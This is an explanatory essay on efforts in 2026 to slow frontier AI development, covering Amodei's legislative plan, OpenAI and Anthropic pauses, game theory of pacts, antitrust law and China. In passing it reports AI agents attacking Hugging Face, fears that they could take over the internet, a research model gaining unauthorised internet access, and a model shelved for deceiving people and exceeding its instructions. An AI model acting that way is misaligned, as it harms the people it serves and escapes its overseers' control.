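Dario Amodei published his first essay on pacing about ten days later. He had two main reasons for changing his mind about speed: AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of AI agents, as badly aligned as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger if developers used it for alignment research. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) reports that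 Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, did too.

Public support of this kind suggests to each company that the others might be willing to slow down, which matters if the main obstacle is that nobody wants to go first. But an executive who expects no pact can support one without having to slow down.

### Amodei's plan for legislation

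In November Amodei turned to legislation, proposing mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a government power to block risky training, and limits on how quickly AI can help to improve AI. Under those limits, developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

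Legislation would let each developer slow down knowing that its American rivals had to do the same. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg*. He was accusing Amodei of seeking rules that would protect his own company from competition. The charge has some merit, because large companies can spread the fixed costs of audits and embedded evaluators over far more revenue than small ones can, and a leading developer benefits if rules make it harder for rivals to catch up.

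Amodei had already written in September that Anthropic argued for regulation even when this led to accusations of regulatory capture. That shows persistence but doesn't answer the charge. A better reply is that Anthropic applied some of the rules to itself before asking lawmakers to impose them. Its February policy also recommended sparing smaller developers from unnecessary compliance work. The proposed wait might even hurt the leader most. If a law covered only models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own rule does, a follower could keep catching up while the leader waited. Whom the wait would hurt therefore depends largely on how the law defines the models it covers.

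Karpf objects instead to Anthropic's chief executive deciding how fast everyone should go when Anthropic is winning the race. He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine. Someone could accept Karpf's argument and still support every item in Amodei's plan, as long as others wrote the law.

### Slowing down alone

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work without waiting for an agreement. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) give the dates of OpenAI's pauses. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) covers OpenAI's cancelled model release.

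| Developer and date in 2026 | What it did | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Paused some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks | Safety, after the Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI, September 20 to October 1 | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| OpenAI, September | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model fell short of company standards in alignment tests |
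| Anthropic, November | Delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks | To improve security and alignment, with no particular incident |
| Anthropic, November | Adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for capabilities research | To try out a speed limit |

Karnofsky had predicted in February that no leading company would unilaterally slow down significantly because of a policy like Anthropic's. These steps don't clearly prove him wrong. OpenAI's pauses lasted about two weeks or less and were mostly responses to its own accidents, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Shelving a model that deceives people or exceeds its instructions also makes commercial sense, since customers would not want it. Anthropic's delay is a better counterexample because Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted it. But outsiders can't easily check how long the delay is,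 because they don't know when training would otherwise have begun.

The effect on safety may be very small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, according to Lifland. That is about one day for every 17 days of delay. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and other developers have not promised to wait.

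Waiting after every new model could delay progress much more than delaying training once. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested Amodei's proposed rule using the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress. They estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If they are right, even the 60-day rule would provide much less than the year or two of delay that Amodei wanted.

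Häggström compares Anthropic to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 kilometres per hour to 85. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that there will be six more generations of Claude after AI begins to improve itself. Six 14-day waits would add only 12 weeks, even if all capabilities research stopped during each one. But the rule restricts only the use of the new model during the wait, and Anthropic can still use that model for safety research.

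### Why a third developer changes the bargain

When more than two developers are bargaining, one can stay out of a pact and benefit while the others slow down. This can't happen with only two, because a refusal by either one ends the deal.

Suppose five developers are equally matched. Each developer that slows down loses 3 but makes the world safer by an amount worth 1 to each of the five. These numbers are invented, and they leave out any customers a faster developer might take from slower ones.

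| Developers that slow down | Gain to each of them | Gain to each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | None left out |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | −2 | 1 |

All five developers would be better off slowing down together than racing together. But if four are sure to slow down, the fifth gains 4 by racing and only 2 by joining them, so each would like to be the one that keeps racing. They could spend months waiting for someone else to sign, like two negotiators in a war of attrition.

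They could remove this temptation by agreeing that the pact takes effect only if all five sign. A company that refused would then gain nothing, instead of the 2 it would gain by signing. But the last company to sign could demand special treatment, such as looser limits or a later starting date, because the other four would lose 8 in total without its signature. The pact would also fail if one company refused to sign on any terms, perhaps because its government forbade it. A pact that needs only four signatures could take effect despite one refusal but not two, since three developers gain nothing by slowing down without the others.

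The developers would also have to agree on where each must stop. *AI breakout time* describes two ways to freeze AI at its current frontier. Each company could stay at its present level, or those behind could catch up with the leader and then stop. The leader would prefer the first option because it preserves its lead, while the others would prefer the second. The public may see both as equally safe because both keep the most capable AI from advancing, but the second would give more companies dangerous models.

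### When a pact might be illegal

Even if developers agreed on every term, antitrust law might not allow them to sign. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. But they treat some agreements, including those between competitors to limit what they produce, as illegal without considering the reasons for them. Felstead warns that a court could see a joint pause this way, because the companies would be promising each other not to develop or release products.

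The legal risk depends on how the scheme is designed. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous abilities. The other developers are told about the failure and pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the problem. If each company decided for itself whether to pause, there would be little legal risk because there would be no agreement. A formal agreement would be much riskier. The risk would fall between the two if each company signed a separate contract with the same auditor, since one company's failed test would still stop its competitors' work.

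A pact is easier to enforce if it has clear promises, inspections and penalties, but these would also help a prosecutor prove that the companies had an agreement.

Arguing that the pact made the public safer might not help. Engineers who had banned competitive bidding once argued in court that price competition would make buildings dangerous, and the Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about AI, because a catastrophe could hurt people who never bought the product. But a company would have to risk years in court and triple damages to find out. State attorneys general can also sue, even if federal officials don't, so the state legislators who asked developers to negotiate a framework could not promise that it would be legal.

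Legal uncertainty may already discourage cooperation that is less controversial than a joint pause. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that American developers are not working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their models' abilities, though legal uncertainty may not be the only reason. They would all gain from stopping this, and none would have to delay its own products. If they can't cooperate on that, a joint pause will be harder still.

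Congress could solve most of the problem by ordering developers to stop when their models reached a certain level, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but not the most likely. In the meantime, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on cooperation between competitors and could explain when a safety pact would be acceptable. Felstead doesn't want a general exemption for AI companies, which could use safety as a cover for ordinary collusion.

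### How to check, and what to do about China

As Fearon argued about arms control, parties have little reason to bargain seriously over a deal that they expect others to break. Developers can see when a rival releases a model, but not what the rival is training. The evaluators that Amodei wants inside each company could report whether that company was keeping to a speed limit. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, but they can't tell Anthropic what happens at companies that don't let them in.

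The parties also need something to measure. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers create AI above a given level of capability. Yet Anthropic changed its policy partly because it could not tell when a model had crossed such a level. A limit on dates or computing power would be easier to check, but developers could still make better use of the same time and computers.

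A pact among American companies would not bind Chinese ones. Axios reports a fear among American developers and policymakers that they will hand the lead to China, where companies are closing the gap with models that anyone can download. An American pact could give its members the benefits of a slowdown only while they stayed ahead, so a shorter lead would make a slowdown more dependent on China's agreement.

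Amodei and Lifland disagree about a pause, and therefore about how to approach China. Amodei wants the United States to seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its export restrictions. He welcomed White House steps in September towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Lifland wants the United States to pause first, partly to show China that it is serious about a deal. If China still seemed determined to race, he would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

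Lifland's pause would therefore be an offer the United States could withdraw. China would have reason to believe a threat to resume development, since the United States would prefer racing to losing its lead. But China might pretend to negotiate while it caught up, so the two sides would need a way to check on each other before the American lead disappeared.

### Who signed the Paris Call

On November 9, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the voluntary Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signers promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

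The words "where appropriate" leave much to each company's judgment, so a developer that thought its present tests were enough could sign without changing them. Vague wording is a common way to get many parties to accept one text. Even so, the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, did not join, and neither did Google and Meta, two of the strongest American developers.

Their absence suggests that even weak terms are not enough to get everyone to sign, and a pact to slow down would require far more. It doesn't show that the absentees reject safety agreements. Google and Meta had signed the White House accord six weeks earlier, and a government may stay out of a French initiative for diplomatic reasons.

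The promise to share alerts could still be useful. It gives companies some practice in telling competitors about failures, and it should raise fewer legal problems than a pause because nobody promises to produce less. But it doesn't reveal how fast each company is training its next model, which members of a slowdown pact would most need to know.

### An offer, a signal or a gift?

A developer that slows down alone may be trying to get others to do the same. Its move works as an offer only if the others know what it wants from them and what will change if they agree. Anthropic's June statement about a verified pause roughly meets this test. Its November steps don't, because it promised to take them regardless of what its rivals did. Anthropic could have offered, for example, to wait 14 days now and 60 once two named competitors did the same, although a public proposal like that could itself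 raise legal questions.

Starting with a short wait limits a developer's loss if its rivals don't follow. Suppose the developer loses 2 units by waiting, and the extra safety is worth 5 units to it if its rivals also wait. Going first is worthwhile if the chance of persuading them is above 40 percent. If a wait three times as long triples both the loss and the benefit, the threshold is still 40 percent, but the developer loses 6 units instead of 2 if its rivals ignore it. But rivals may not take a very small step seriously.

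Slowing down can also signal that a developer is worried, if a less worried developer would not do the same. Anthropic's share price rose after it announced its November steps. If investors reward such announcements, a company that cared only about profit might make them too. A long pause by the leading developer would be much harder to dismiss, but Karnofsky warned that it could look like crying wolf if the evidence of danger was still ambiguous.

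If competitors neither follow nor learn anything, the move gives them at least six weeks to catch up, while the public gets perhaps two or three days. They benefit less if Anthropic uses the time well, since its smaller-scale research continues and better security could prevent a serious accident.

Rivals may also copy a developer's safety practices to compete for staff, which Amodei says has happened with some of Anthropic's. This competition could spread practices that attract staff and are easy to adopt. It would probably be less effective at getting rivals to accept a long delay, because a company that waits for months may lose researchers to one that doesn't.

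Developers have had more success exchanging information. On December 4 Anthropic published relative figures for its models' pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text during its main training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, says Anthropic was reciprocating, which implies that another developer had published such figures first. He thinks the measure could help monitor a slowdown if developers combined it with other measures. Neither company had to slow down to publish its figures, and each could see what the other had disclosed before deciding whether to reveal more.
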